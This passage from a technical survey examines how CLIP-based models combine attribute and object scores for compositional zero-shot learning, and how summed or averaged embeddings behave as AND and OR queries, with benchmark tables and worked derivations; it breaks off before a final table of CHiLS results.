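Li, Liu and Yao (2025), in *Compositional Zero-Shot Learning with Contextualized Cues and Adaptive Contrastive Training*, avoid a hard choice by passing several candidate objects to the attribute step. Their model first computes object probabilities with the prompt "a photo of [object]". The attribute prompt is "a photo of [attribute] object", where "object" is a placeholder with its own word vector $e$. The model mixes the word vectors $w_{o_i}$ of the $k$ most probable objects into this placeholder:

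$$e'=(1-r)\,e+r\sum_{i=1}^{k}p(o_i\mid x)\,w_{o_i}$$

The setting $r$ controls how strong the hint is. For the pale, round food, the placeholder moves mostly towards "banana" and a little towards "bread". The model then encodes all the attribute prompts with the new placeholder, computes the attribute probabilities, and multiplies them by the object probabilities.

During training, Li and colleagues stop the attribute loss from changing the object vectors through the hints, so that attribute features don't interfere with object recognition. In one of their examples, a CLIP-based model mistook the colour of a dress for the object and answered "bright orange" for a picture labelled "draped silk". Hints also pass on errors, because a wrong object guess gives the attribute prompt the wrong context.

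This procedure only approximates $p(a\mid o,x)$, because the model computes one list of attribute probabilities per image and uses it for every candidate object. If the hint made that list exactly right for bananas, "sliced banana" would score highest, at 40 percent, but "sliced bread" would still get about 22 percent instead of zero. Wu and colleagues' model also produces a single list per image, using features of the image's likely object to determine which parts of the picture matter for the attribute.

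Wu and colleagues found that guidance from the object helps modestly on C-GQA with an image encoder that was not trained on captions. In the closed world, guidance from the image's object features gave an AUC of 8.2, compared with 7.7 for guidance from object names and 7.6 for guidance from attribute names.

### Implausible pairs

In the open-world setting, a product assigns probability to pairs that hardly exist. For example, a blurred brown shape might be classified as a dog (55 percent) or a pear (45 percent), and as ripe (60 percent) or wet (40 percent). The product ranks "ripe dog" first at 33 percent, ahead of "ripe pear" at 27 percent.

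Bayes' rule shows what is missing. To isolate it, suppose that attributes look the same on every object: the attribute classifier's image features $x_a$ depend only on the attribute, and the object classifier's features $x_o$ depend only on the object. Suppose also that the two sets of features are independent once the pair is known. Then

$$p(a,o\mid x_a,x_o)\;\propto\;p(a\mid x_a)\;p(o\mid x_o)\cdot\frac{p(a,o)}{p(a)\,p(o)}$$

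The last factor compares how often the attribute and the object occur together with how often they would by chance. It is close to zero for "ripe dog".

Researchers approximate this factor with feasibility scores. CompCos derives them from the training pairs, assuming that similar objects can have similar attributes. Karthik and colleagues instead used ConceptNet, a graph of words and phrases linked by relations, which also works when no training image has both an attribute label and an object label. They scored each pair by the cosine similarity between ConceptNet's vectors for the attribute and the object, and removed pairs that scored zero or below. This sets the factor to 0 for the removed pairs and 1 for the rest. It eliminates "ripe dog" if the two words are unrelated in ConceptNet, but it treats the remaining pairs alike, whether common or rare. It can also keep an impossible pair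 if the two words are related.

Removing implausible pairs does not solve the open-world problem. Zheng, Zhu and Nevatia (2023) did not filter pairs in *CAILA*, and they blamed this for their model's drop in AUC on MIT-States, from 23.4 in the closed world to 8.2 in the open world. Liu, Li and Niu (2026) did filter pairs in *Shift by Analogy for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning*, but their model's AUC fell about as much, from 24.3 to 8.3. The models differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't measure the filter's effect, but most of the difficulty evidently comes from plausible pairs. Each model's best accuracy on seen pairs, which evaluators measure with unseen pairs ruled out, was the same in both settings. Accuracy on unseen pairs fell from about 55 to about 20 percent.

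### Recent results

On MIT-States in the closed-world setting, CLIP with joint prompts reached an AUC of 11.0 without any training on the dataset, compared with 1.6 for attributes as operators. On UT-Zappos, the operators scored 25.9 and CLIP only 5.0, again without training on the dataset, so training on labelled shoe images helped more there than pretraining on internet captions.

CSP scores only the pair. In *Troika*, Huang, Gong and colleagues (2023) added separate predictions of the attribute and the object, and most of the strongest later models have kept some form of all three predictions. *DIFFCZSL* (2026) calls the two designs single-path and multi-path and proposes an extra training loss that works with either. The models below all use ViT-L/14, the large version of CLIP. The numbers are AUCs, closed world first and open world second.

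| Model | MIT-States | UT-Zappos | C-GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, untrained | 11.0 / 3.0 | 5.0 / 2.2 | 1.4 / 0.3 |
| CSP | 19.4 / 5.7 | 33.0 / 22.7 | 6.2 / 1.2 |
| Troika | 22.1 / 7.2 | 41.7 / 33.0 | 12.4 / 2.7 |
| CAILA | 23.4 / 8.2 | 44.1 / 32.8 | 14.8 / 3.1 |
| Li and colleagues | 22.7 / 8.8 | 44.3 / 35.0 | – / 3.2 |
| LOGICZSL (2025) | 23.4 / 8.7 | 45.8 / 36.2 | 15.3 / 3.4 |
| Wu and colleagues | – | – | 15.4 / 3.6 |
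| Liu and colleagues | 24.3 / 8.3 | 45.5 / 35.4 | 17.3 / 4.4 |

Liu and colleagues' method has the best closed-world results on MIT-States and C-GQA. They write that it consistently beats strong baselines in both the closed-world and open-world settings, but in their table LOGICZSL does better in the open world on MIT-States and UT-Zappos.

Encoder size matters as much as the scoring rule. With a smaller CLIP, Zheng and colleagues got 16.1 on MIT-States instead of 23.4, and CSP dropped from 19.4 to 12.4. Results from different papers are therefore only comparable when the encoders match.

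*Progressive Reasoning with Primitive Correction for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (2026) has a multimodal language model generate the attribute and the object as text instead of scoring every candidate. AUC therefore does not directly apply.

### Ways of combining the scores

The models that use all three predictions combine them differently. Write $p(c\mid x)$ for the probability from the joint prompt.

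| Model | Score of the pair |
|---|---|
| Troika | $p(c\mid x)+p(a\mid x)\,p(o\mid x)$ |
| Li and colleagues | $\alpha\,p(c\mid x)+(1-\alpha)\,p(a\mid x)\,p(o\mid x)$ |
| Wu and colleagues | $p(c\mid x)+p(a\mid x)+p(o\mid x)$ |
| Kim and colleagues | sum of three cosines |

Under the first two rules, a pair can win either because the joint prompt matches or because both separate predictions do. Wu and colleagues say they add the separate probabilities because multiplying them can make the result vanishingly small. Adding the logarithms would also prevent that, and would rank pairs by their product. When the probabilities themselves are added, a high one makes up more for a low one. An object at 90 percent with an attribute at 1 percent has a sum of 0.91 and a product of 0.009, while a pair at 40 percent each has a lower sum, 0.80, but a higher product, 0.16.

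Zheng and colleagues take a different position on paper. They argue that separate predictions may be ineffective, since an attribute can change an object's appearance so much, and they use only a score for the pair. But their text vector for the pair is an average of three embeddings, for the attribute, the object and the joint prompt:

$$v\cdot\tfrac13\big(t_a+t_o+t_{a,o}\big)=\tfrac13\big(v\cdot t_a+v\cdot t_o+v\cdot t_{a,o}\big)$$

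This is the summed query again, with the joint prompt as a third term. Training has adjusted the encoders so that the sum works well.

### Comparisons within the same model

Comparisons that change one part of a model show more directly whether separate evidence is enough. Li and colleagues started with the pair score alone and added the other parts one at a time. The numbers are AUCs, closed world first:

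| Scoring | MIT-States | UT-Zappos |
|---|---|---|
| Pair only | 19.1 / 6.1 | 33.8 / 27.1 |
| Plus product of attribute and object | 21.1 / 7.4 | 36.2 / 29.9 |
| Plus object hints for the attribute | 22.2 / 8.5 | 38.1 / 31.1 |
| Plus training against near-miss pairs | 22.7 / 8.8 | 44.3 / 35.0 |

In the open-world setting, the product helped only with unseen pairs. On MIT-States, it raised accuracy on unseen pairs from 16.7 to 21.1 percent but lowered accuracy on seen pairs from 45.8 to 45.0 percent. On UT-Zappos, unseen accuracy rose from 52 to 60 percent and seen accuracy fell slightly. One would expect this if a pair score learns the training pairs well and separate predictions carry over better to new ones.

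The object hints had nearly the opposite effect. On MIT-States, they raised seen accuracy from 45.0 to 49.9 percent but unseen accuracy by only 0.4 points. On UT-Zappos, they lowered unseen accuracy by 2 points. What the model learns about how an attribute looks on particular objects seems to transfer poorly to new combinations, where the conditional formula was supposed to help most.

The last row concerns binding. In a picture of a woman in a ruffled jacket and black trousers, a product can yield "ruffled pants", since both words match something in the image. Li and colleagues took the model's most probable wrong attribute or object, formed a near-miss pair with it, and trained the model to score the correct pair higher. The gain was largest on UT-Zappos, where the pictures show shoes, so an attribute can hardly belong to another garment. There, the training probably helped the model distinguish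 similar materials such as suede and sheepskin, as Li and colleagues suggest.

Huang and colleagues found a similar benefit on UT-Zappos when they added the product to two existing models. CLIP's AUC rose from 5.0 to 8.2, and the AUC of CoOp, which learns the opening words of the prompt, rose from 18.8 to 28.3. On the same dataset, Vaish and colleagues found that joint prompts beat summed prompts in frozen CLIP, so separate evidence about the attribute and object can improve a joint prompt's results even if it performs worse alone. For the trained models, some of the gain may come from the additional training on attributes and objects rather than the formula used at test time.

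Neither comparison includes the product alone, so they show that separate evidence adds something to a pair score but not whether the pair score is needed. The closest available test of the product alone is a comparison between different models. Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Tuning for Zero-shot Compositional Learning*, trained a CLIP-like model that ranks pairs by the product only. In the open-world setting, its AUC was 29.8 on UT-Zappos, against 22.7 for CSP, and 4.1 on MIT-States, against 5.7 for CSP. Zhang and colleagues also tuned the image side, which CSP leaves unchanged, so these differences can't be attributed to the scoring rule alone.

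Zheng and colleagues' experiments come closest to testing a sum of embeddings. They averaged the attribute and object embeddings with the joint prompt's embedding, which worked modestly better than the joint prompt's embedding alone. With the smaller CLIP on MIT-States, the AUC rose from 14.4 to 15.2, or from 15.4 to 16.1 when the image encoder also mixed attribute and object features.

Liu and colleagues use addition in another way, to estimate what an unseen pair looks like. For every seen pair they compute a residual $r$, the average image embedding minus the text embedding. For "sliced bread" they then calculate

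$$r_{\text{sliced tomato}}-r_{\text{fresh tomato}}+r_{\text{fresh bread}}$$

They average the results of all such analogies, add the average to the text embedding of "sliced bread", and refine the result with a small network. If each residual consists of an attribute part, an object part and an interaction between the two, the parts for "tomato" and "fresh" cancel, leaving those for "sliced" and "bread". The interactions of the three other pairs remain, but the analogy can't supply the one specific to sliced bread.

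For 400 unseen pairs in MIT-States, this raised the average cosine with the centre of the pair's real images from 0.29 to 0.54. A second estimate, based on other attributes of the same object, reached 0.55. But the residuals also move text embeddings across the modality gap into the region where images lie, which brings wrong candidates closer too. Removing the analogies lowered the AUC only from 24.3 to 24.2. Replacing all the residuals with zeros changed the AUC by less than 0.05, although Liu and colleagues cite that test as evidence that the residuals contain a real signal. They ran the experiments with a single random seed, so differences this small are weak evidence.

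Liu and colleagues' model also adds separate scores for the attribute and the object, at a tenth of the weight of the direct match with the joint prompt. Without the training losses for these two scores, attribute accuracy on MIT-States fell from 31.1 to 17.7 percent and object accuracy from 50.6 to 28.1 percent, but the AUC for pairs fell only from 24.3 to 23.9. Li and colleagues gained five times as much from separate predictions on the same dataset, but they kept CLIP's encoders frozen. Liu and colleagues adapted both encoders, which may have improved the match with the joint prompt and left less for the separate scores to correct.

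## How CLIP embeds an image that shows two things

Each image in MIT-States and UT-Zappos has a single object label, so tests on these datasets can't show how CLIP embeds a picture of an umbrella and a dog. The sum of the text embeddings for "umbrella" and "dog" can act as an AND query only if pictures of both objects have embeddings closer to it in direction than pictures of just one do.

### An argument that two objects must add up

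Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, asked where perfect encoders would place a two-object image. They assumed a simplified world with $M$ objects, none of which is a kind of another, and one representative image of each. They mainly required that an image score higher with the label of an object it shows than with that of one it lacks. According to their Lemma 1, the embedding of a two-object image must then be a superposition, the sum of the two single-object embeddings scaled to length 1.

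The proof turns the requirement into an optimisation problem. Let $v_1,\dots,v_M$ be the embeddings of the single-object images. The embedding $v$ of a picture with objects 1 and 2 should be similar to $v_1$ and $v_2$ and dissimilar to the rest, so it should maximise

$$v\cdot v_1+v\cdot v_2-\sum_{j=3}^{M}v\cdot v_j\;=\;v\cdot\Big(2v_1+2v_2-\sum_{j=1}^{M}v_j\Big)$$

Kang and colleagues argue that the $M$ vectors point in all directions and roughly cancel, which makes the last sum close to zero. What remains is the dot product of $v$ with $2(v_1+v_2)$. It is largest when $v$ points the same way:

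$$v_{12}=\frac{v_1+v_2}{\|v_1+v_2\|}$$

The cancellation is a strong assumption. It holds if the vectors are spaced evenly around the origin, like the corners of a tetrahedron, and a later part of the paper derives such an arrangement as the ideal one. But if the vectors are perpendicular to each other, the sum of 500 of them has a length of about 22, compared with 2.8 for $2v_1+2v_2$. The best $v$ then points mainly away from the 498 absent objects, and its cosine with $v_1+v_2$ is only 0.06. Real CLIP embeddings all share a large component, so they don't cancel unless someone subtracts the mean first.

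The perpendicular case also shows that an embedding can meet the requirement without being a superposition. The best $v$ has a cosine of 0.045 with each of the two objects shown and −0.045 with every other object, so the right objects still score highest. An embedding can also differ from a superposition by having a component perpendicular to all the object vectors. After normalisation, this component shrinks every object's score by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. It could encode something else about the picture, such as which object is red.

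A simpler argument supports superposition under a different requirement. Let $v$ be the embedding of the two-object picture, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ the embeddings of the single-object pictures. Suppose the lower of $v$'s cosines with $v_1$ and $v_2$ should be as high as possible. It can't exceed the average of the two cosines, which is $v\cdot(v_1+v_2)/2$. That average is highest when $v$ is the normalised sum, where the two cosines are equal, so the lower cosine is highest there too. But CLIP's training only matches each image with its own caption, so only measurement can show whether real embeddings add up.

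### How well real embeddings add up

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) tested this in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* with artificial scenes that cover a full range of object pairs. CLEVR shows cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours, and CLEVR-2D replaces them with flat shapes. PUG:SPARE is more realistic, with 7,392 pictures of two animals in eight species and 12 colours. For the text encoder, they wrote 10,000 captions that each name two objects, such as "a red cube and a blue sphere".

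They computed a vector for each coloured object by averaging the embeddings of all the scenes that contain it. They then predicted each scene's embedding $f(s)$ from the sum of its two object vectors $u_{o_1}$ and $u_{o_2}$, and measured the fit with

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_s\|f(s)-u_{o_1}-u_{o_2}\|^2}{\sum_s\|f(s)-\bar f\|^2}$$

where $\bar f$ is the average scene embedding. A perfect prediction gives 1, and predicting the average for every scene gives 0. In a second version, each object had a separate vector for each position in the scene. The last column shows how often the scene closest to the predicted embedding was the right one, using the position-specific vectors.

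| Embeddings | $R^2$ | $R^2$ with positions | Right scene found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, captions | 0.90 | 0.92 | 97% |
| CLIP, PUG:SPARE images | 0.75 | 0.84 | 93% |
| CLIP, CLEVR images | 0.78 | 0.83 | 94% |
| CLIP, CLEVR-2D images | 0.75 | 0.77 | 82% |
| Untrained network, captions | 0.47 | 0.69 | 42% |
| Untrained network, PUG:SPARE images | 0.47 | 0.53 | 25% |

An additive model explains about half of the variation in an untrained network's embeddings, so some of the additivity comes from the inputs and the architecture. CLIP's embeddings are considerably more additive than the untrained network's.

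Each object vector is itself partly the sum of a colour vector and a shape or species vector. Predicting scene embeddings from these smaller vectors gave an $R^2$ of 0.83 for captions and 0.30 for PUG:SPARE images. The $R^2$ for images was 0.71 when the vectors depended on position.

If scenes are sums of objects, then subtracting one object vector and adding another should replace the object. Uselis and colleagues calculated, for example,

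$$f(\text{red cube, blue sphere})-u_{\text{red cube}}+u_{\text{green cube}}$$

and looked for the nearest real scene. On CLEVR, it was the intended one practically every time. When the object vectors came from pictures of single objects, the method still succeeded 97 percent of the time. This is the result closest to Lemma 1, because it shows that the difference between two single-object pictures carries over to pictures with two objects. It doesn't show that a two-object embedding is the sum of two single-object ones, since anything that the red cube and green cube pictures have in common cancels in the subtraction.

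The swaps worked much less well when the two objects shared a colour or a shape. On CLEVR, the success rate fell to 38 percent with averaged object vectors and 8 percent with vectors from single-object pictures. Uselis and colleagues suggest that the two objects' features overlap and interfere with each other. Swapping only part of an object vector often worked better in these scenes. One possible reason is that the embedding of a picture of a red cube and a red sphere doesn't contain "red" twice, so subtracting the whole vector for one red object removes too much.

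The fit was somewhat worse with more complex pictures. For CLEVR scenes with three objects, $R^2$ was 0.72 and the predicted embedding found the right scene 76 percent of the time, or 65 percent when objects partly hid each other. Uselis and colleagues also used an image generator to make 625 product photographs of pairs such as a striped mug and a floral umbrella. The sum of object vectors found the right photograph 54 percent of the time, compared with 0.16 percent expected by chance. They did not test ordinary photographs because they know of no real collection that contains all the combinations the method needs.

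### What superposition does for a summed query

Suppose that the embedding of a picture with an umbrella and a dog really is the normalised sum of two single-object embeddings. Let each single-object picture score $s$ with its own label and $c$ with the other label, and let $\rho$ be the cosine between the two pictures. The summed query "umbrella" plus "dog" then gives these totals:

$$\text{one object: } s+c\qquad\qquad\text{both objects: }\frac{2(s+c)}{\sqrt{2+2\rho}}$$

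The picture with both objects has a higher total than either single-object picture whenever $\rho$ is below 1 and $s+c$ is positive. With invented but realistic values of $s=0.28$, $c=0.14$ and $\rho=0.6$, the picture with both objects gets 0.47 and each single-object picture gets 0.42. Superposition therefore makes the summed query behave more like AND.

The umbrella close-up in the earlier example outranked the street scene because its total of 0.48 was well above the 0.42 assumed here for a typical single-object picture. Kang and colleagues' simplified world has only one image per object, so it excludes unusually strong matches like the close-up.

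### Dilution

Although the total rises when a dog joins the umbrella, the umbrella score itself falls from 0.28 to 0.235. Each further object takes another share of the vector. If a picture shows $k$ objects and all pairs have the same cosine $\rho$, the label of each object shown scores

$$\frac{s+(k-1)\,c}{\sqrt{k+k(k-1)\rho}}$$

With the same invented values, the scores are:

| Objects in the picture | Label of an object shown | Label of an absent object | Summed query, both shown | Summed query, only umbrella shown |
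|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.280 | 0.140 | – | 0.420 |
| 2 | 0.235 | 0.157 | 0.470 | 0.391 |
| 3 | 0.218 | 0.163 | 0.436 | 0.381 |
| 4 | 0.209 | 0.167 | 0.418 | 0.376 |
| 8 | 0.195 | 0.174 | 0.391 | 0.369 |

Among pictures with the same number of objects, those with both an umbrella and a dog always rank first. But a picture with an umbrella, a dog and two other objects scores 0.418, slightly less than a picture of only an umbrella. Dilution by other objects can therefore make a summed query fail as an AND search, even when all umbrellas and dogs are equally recognisable and embeddings add perfectly.

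Kang and colleagues measured dilution on photographs from COCO, a dataset that labels the objects in each image. For each image, they averaged its similarity to the labels of all its objects. Images with more labelled objects had lower averages. Beyond about six to eight objects, the average was no higher than the similarity between the same kind of labels and images of random noise.

Superposition predicts this result, but the scores could also be lower because photographs with eight objects tend to show each object smaller and partly hidden. Even when the scores fall to the level of noise images, which is above zero, CLIP's embedding may still contain information about the objects. A search for "dog" depends on whether images with a dog score higher on that label than comparable images without one. In the example above, the gap between an object that is there and one that isn't shrinks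 from 0.14 to 0.02, which is small enough that ordinary variation between photographs can easily change the order.

### The most prominent object

In *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found signs that CLIP favours the most prominent object in an image, whereas a superposition would give each object an equal share. They tested CLIP on COCO, where an image contains on average 2.9 of the 80 object categories. They measured mean average precision, which is high if, for each category, the images that contain the object rank above those that don't. CLIP scored 36.9 percent, while they had expected 65.8 percent based on how often its top label was correct. They conclude that CLIP concentrates on the most iconic object and treats the rest as context.

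They inferred this from the model's outputs and did not vary an object's size in otherwise identical pictures. They also passed the scores through a softmax, which made the categories compete with each other, and this does not happen in a search with a summed query. The size of the effect depends on the set-up. When Chen and colleagues used a large version of CLIP to label training images, its predictions from whole COCO images already reached 64.9 percent.

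Adding predictions from 20 random crops of each image raised that figure to 70.6 percent. Objects that CLIP had missed in the whole image got higher scores in crops where they filled more of the frame. CLIP could recognise those objects, so the misses came from the vector for the whole image.

Unequal shares make a summed query favour pictures that show both concepts less strongly. If the umbrella has 80 percent of the weight in the superposition and the dog 20 percent, the invented values give a score of 0.27 for "umbrella" and 0.18 for "dog". The total is 0.45, still above the 0.42 for a single object, but the lead is 40 percent smaller than with equal shares. Unequal shares affect ranking by the minimum more. The lower score falls from 0.235 to 0.18, so the cut-off of 0.20 from the earlier example would now reject the picture even though it shows a dog.

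### Which colour belongs to which shape

Additive embeddings have another weakness when a description includes attributes. If every object vector is the sum of a colour and a shape, then

$$(\text{red}+\text{cube})+(\text{blue}+\text{sphere})=(\text{blue}+\text{cube})+(\text{red}+\text{sphere})$$

A picture of a red cube and a blue sphere would have the same embedding as a picture of a blue cube and a red sphere, so no query could rank one above the other.

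Kang and colleagues' Lemma 2 derives this result from their requirements. They write the embedding of a red cube as $(1-\delta)\,v_{\text{cube}}+p\,t_{\text{red}}$, where $\delta$ is small because a red cube should still look mostly like a cube. The number $p$ keeps the vector at length 1 and depends only on $\delta$ and the angle between "cube" and "red". If "red" is equally close to "cube" and "sphere", then $p$ is the same for both shapes. The same reasoning gives a single number $q$ for blue. Both pictures therefore have an embedding that points in the direction

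$$(1-\delta)(v_{\text{cube}}+v_{\text{sphere}})+p\,t_{\text{red}}+q\,t_{\text{blue}}$$

The lemma depends on the assumption that redness changes a cube and a sphere by the same vector. Kang and colleagues also simulated embeddings with random deviations from this rule and found that the two pictures still had a cosine of approximately 1. But their own condition for binding only requires the cosine to be less than 1, which a small difference satisfies. The interaction parts described by Trager, Achille and colleagues could provide such a difference. If $e_{\text{red cube}}$ is whatever the embedding of a red cube contains beyond "red" and "cube", the two pictures differ by

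$$e_{\text{red cube}}+e_{\text{blue sphere}}-e_{\text{blue cube}}-e_{\text{red sphere}}$$

Kang and colleagues claim more broadly that no embedding space that compares unit vectors by cosine similarity can represent the basic content of images and also correctly represent binding, spatial relations or negation. They argue that the embedding of "not a dog" would have to point in the opposite direction from that of "a dog". Then "not a dog" and "not a cat" would be no more similar than "a dog" and "a cat", although most pictures fit both negative descriptions.

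Uselis and colleagues built what looks like a counterexample for binding. They trained small dual encoders from scratch on artificial scenes with up to two objects, then tested them on scenes containing only objects not seen in training. With 400 possible objects, the models recognised the new ones reliably after seeing about half of them in training. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy rose from below chance to nearly perfect when the share seen in training rose from 30 to 40 percent. The models also recognised the separate features and, like CLIP, compared unit vectors by cosine. The scenes were lists of symbols or simple coloured squares, so the result shows that binding is possible with this geometry, but not that it would be easy to learn from photographs. It also doesn't address spatial relations or negation.

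The successful models behaved as if they multiplied feature vectors as well as adding them. A simple version adds the element-by-element product of a colour vector and a shape vector for each object. The sums for the two pictures then differ by

$$r\odot c+b\odot s-b\odot c-r\odot s=(r-b)\odot(c-s)$$

where $r$ and $b$ stand for the two colours and $c$ and $s$ for the cube and the sphere. The difference is zero only if, in every position of the vectors, the two colours or the two shapes have the same value. Swapping the colours therefore normally changes the embedding, and the rule also applies to a colour and shape that never occurred together in training.

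### Binding within each encoder

CLIP is very bad at matching colours to objects across images and text. In *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) gave CLIP a picture and two captions, one correct and one with the attributes swapped. CLIP chose the correct caption about half the time, as if it treated each caption as an unordered bag of words.

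They then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, for each kind of object. The probe for "cube" was trained to predict the cube's colour from either the image embedding or the text embedding alone. They tested the probes on combinations that had not appeared in training. PUG:SPAR is an older version of PUG:SPARE in which an object's position reveals part of the answer.

| Scenes | Right caption chosen (chance 50%) | Probe on images | Probe on texts | Probe by chance |
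|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 56% | 96% | 100% | 12% |
| PUG:SPAR | 51% | 99% | 99% | 25% |
| PUG:SPARE | 50% | 95% | 100% | 12% |

Comparing the probes' accuracy with chance overstates how much binding they detect. When Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders only to recognise which attributes were present, without linking them to objects, probes still reached 66 percent on images and 85 percent on texts. Probes on CLIP's embeddings score clearly higher, so the embeddings do contain information about which attribute belongs to which object.

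The information survives in crowded scenes, though less of it in image embeddings than in text embeddings. As the number of objects in CLEVR scenes grew, probe accuracy stayed above 80 percent for texts but fell from about 90 to about 60 percent for images. In another test, a classifier trained on CLIP's image embeddings had to detect a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. It couldn't do this by checking for "red" and "sphere", because both are present whether or not there is a red sphere. The classifier was right more than 80 percent of the time with up to 35 objects. Comparing the same images with captions did no better than chance.

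Uselis and colleagues traced this information to the part of each object vector that is not a sum of concepts. After they subtracted the colour and shape or species vectors from each scene, probes could hardly identify any single feature but still recognised whole objects 85 percent of the time in images and 99 percent in captions. But this part seems to follow no simple rule. When Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's embeddings from lists of features, the predictions for scenes made of new combinations almost always contained the right colours and shapes, but the right objects only about a fifth of the time. If each encoder marks a red cube in its own way, the marks in images and texts are unlikely to match.

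A linear correction can make image and text embeddings match better. Koishigarina and colleagues left both encoders unchanged and multiplied the text embeddings by a matrix $A$, trained on correct and swapped captions, so the score became $v\cdot At$. On CLEVR, the correct caption scored highest 95 percent of the time, up from 58 percent. On the swapped captions in SugarCrepe, a benchmark with real photographs, accuracy rose from 62 to 74 percent. The correction made recognition of single objects slightly worse.

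This contradicts Kang and colleagues' prediction that merely re-projecting CLIP's embeddings would not help. They cite experiments on spatial relations, in which fine-tuning CLIP or adding a trained scoring network left accuracy close to chance. Their prediction may still be right for spatial relations, but it is wrong for binding.

The correction does little for a query that sums single words, such as "red" plus "cube". Because $A$ is linear, the corrected query is still a sum of separate terms for "red" and "cube", so it doesn't specify that the cube is red. A picture of a blue cube next to a red sphere matches both terms, which makes it a correct result for AND but not for a user who wants a red cube. A better match between the encoders could help more when the query sums "a red cube" and "a blue sphere", because each text pairs a color with a shape. The query "umbrella" plus "dog" assigns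 no attributes, so it doesn't need binding.

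## Averaged vectors as a stand-in for either concept

People also add CLIP vectors to find images that match any one of several descriptions. For example, a picture should count as a pear whether it fits "a photo of a pear" or "a drawing of a pear", and as a pet whether it shows a dog or a goldfish. To cover all the cases with one vector, people commonly average their text embeddings, which ranks images in a search the same way as the sum.

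### Many phrasings of one class

In their original work on CLIP, Radford and colleagues put each class name into 80 hand-written templates, encoded the 80 texts, and used the average embedding as the class vector. This technique, called prompt ensembling, became standard. In *Embracing Diversity*, Moayeri, Rabbat and colleagues (2024) applied the same 80 templates to every method they compared, so that the baselines would do as well as possible.

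Averaging works here because the phrasings largely agree. Suppose a photograph scores 0.30 with "umbrella" and 0.29 with "parasol". An OR that takes the maximum gives it 0.30, and the average gives it 0.295. As long as the two scores rise and fall together across images, the two rules rank them nearly the same. The average even has an advantage, because the quirks of individual texts partly cancel, as they do in ideal words, whereas the maximum selects whichever text happens to score too high.

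The average also stays close to every phrasing. If $k$ text embeddings of length 1 all have cosine $\rho$ with each other, each of them has this cosine with their average:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}}$$

| Number of texts | $\rho=0.9$ | $\rho=0.7$ | $\rho=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| 80 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

The average of 80 text embeddings can stand in for all of them when the texts are similar phrasings, but it has almost nothing in common with any of them when the embeddings are perpendicular. CLIP's text embeddings are never that far apart, because they share a large component. But that component does little to distinguish a dog from a goldfish, and removing it can leave the embeddings close to perpendicular.

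### Kinds that look different

Suppose a classifier represents "pet" by the average of "dog" and "goldfish", and "fruit" by the average of "orange" and "apple". A photograph of a goldfish scores 0.30 with "goldfish" and 0.14 with "dog". Because of the goldfish's colour and shape, it also scores 0.23 with "orange" and 0.22 with "apple". The average is 0.22 for "pet" and 0.225 for "fruit", so the classifier labels the goldfish a fruit. Averaging lowers the "pet" score because the goldfish doesn't look like a dog, which is irrelevant to whether it is a pet. Using the higher of each category's two scores gives the right answer, with 0.30 for "pet" and 0.23 for "fruit".

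An average can also favour mixtures over clear examples. Let $a$ and $b$ be perpendicular vectors of length 1. An image exactly halfway between them has the embedding $(a+b)/\sqrt2$, and its score with the sum is

$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}\cdot(a+b)=\sqrt2\approx1.41$$

An image at $a$ or $b$ scores only 1, so the sum ranks the halfway image first, whatever it shows. An OR should instead rank all three images equally if the halfway image is a photograph of both things, and rank it below the other two if it is a hybrid or some third thing that resembles both.

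Taking the maximum of the two similarities also favors some images over others. It gives the pure examples 1 and the halfway image 0.71, so it ranks a hybrid correctly but underrates a photograph of both things. Log-sum-exp does nearly the same at CLIP's usual logit scale.

### One cap on the sphere

The images that score above a positive cut-off for a single query vector form a cap on the sphere, a round region centred on the query. When $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular, a cap centred on their midpoint must extend 45 degrees to include both. It then includes everything between them, and also images well off to the side. For example, an image that has a cosine of 0.5 with each concept and is otherwise unrelated to them scores $0.5+0.5=1$, as much as a perfect example of either concept.

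No other choice of query vector avoids the problem. Suppose two images $v_1$ and $v_2$ both score at least $c$ with a query $q$, where $c$ is positive. Any image on the shortest path between them is a mixture $\alpha v_1+\beta v_2$ with positive weights, scaled to length 1. Its score is

$$\frac{\alpha\,v_1\cdot q+\beta\,v_2\cdot q}{\|\alpha v_1+\beta v_2\|}\;\ge\;c\,\frac{\alpha+\beta}{\|\alpha v_1+\beta v_2\|}\;\ge\;c$$

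The last step holds because the length of the mixture can't exceed $\alpha+\beta$. The same argument applies to an average, to the embedding of "an umbrella or a dog", and to a vector trained for the purpose. A cut-off on the maximum of two scores instead selects two separate caps.

How much this matters depends on what the collection contains. If there are no images between the two clusters and few off to the side, one cap can work well as an OR, as it did for the four photographs in the earlier example. But the zebra-like picture that Berasi and colleagues got from "tiger" plus "horse" suggests a third concept can lie in between. In a collection with many zebras, an averaged query for "tiger or horse" might return zebras ahead of tigers.

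### Scoring each kind separately

A classifier can avoid averaging by comparing the image with each kind of thing in a class and then reporting the class that contains the best match. *CHiLS* (Novack, McAuley and colleagues, 2023) does this for classes with broad or uninformative names, such as CIFAR20's "large man-made outdoor things", which covers bridges, roads, castles and skyscrapers. It lists the kinds in each class using either an existing hierarchy or the language model GPT-3. CLIP then computes a probability for every kind in every class. The method multiplies each kind's probability by the probability of its class, computed separately from the class names, and picks the class of the kind with the highest product.

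Both softmax denominators are the same for all candidates when CLIP classifies one image, so

$$p(\text{kind}\mid I)\;p(\text{class}\mid I)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\lambda\,(s_{\text{kind}}+s_{\text{class}})\big)$$

CHiLS picks the class with the highest value of $s_{\text{class}}+\max s_{\text{kind}}$. Taking the maximum acts as an OR over the kinds. Adding the class name's score then works like a summed query, so a strong match with "castle" can make up for a weak match with "large man-made outdoor things".

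Novack and colleagues tested the method with a large version of CLIP. These are the accuracies, in percent, on the seven datasets for which they had a real hierarchy:

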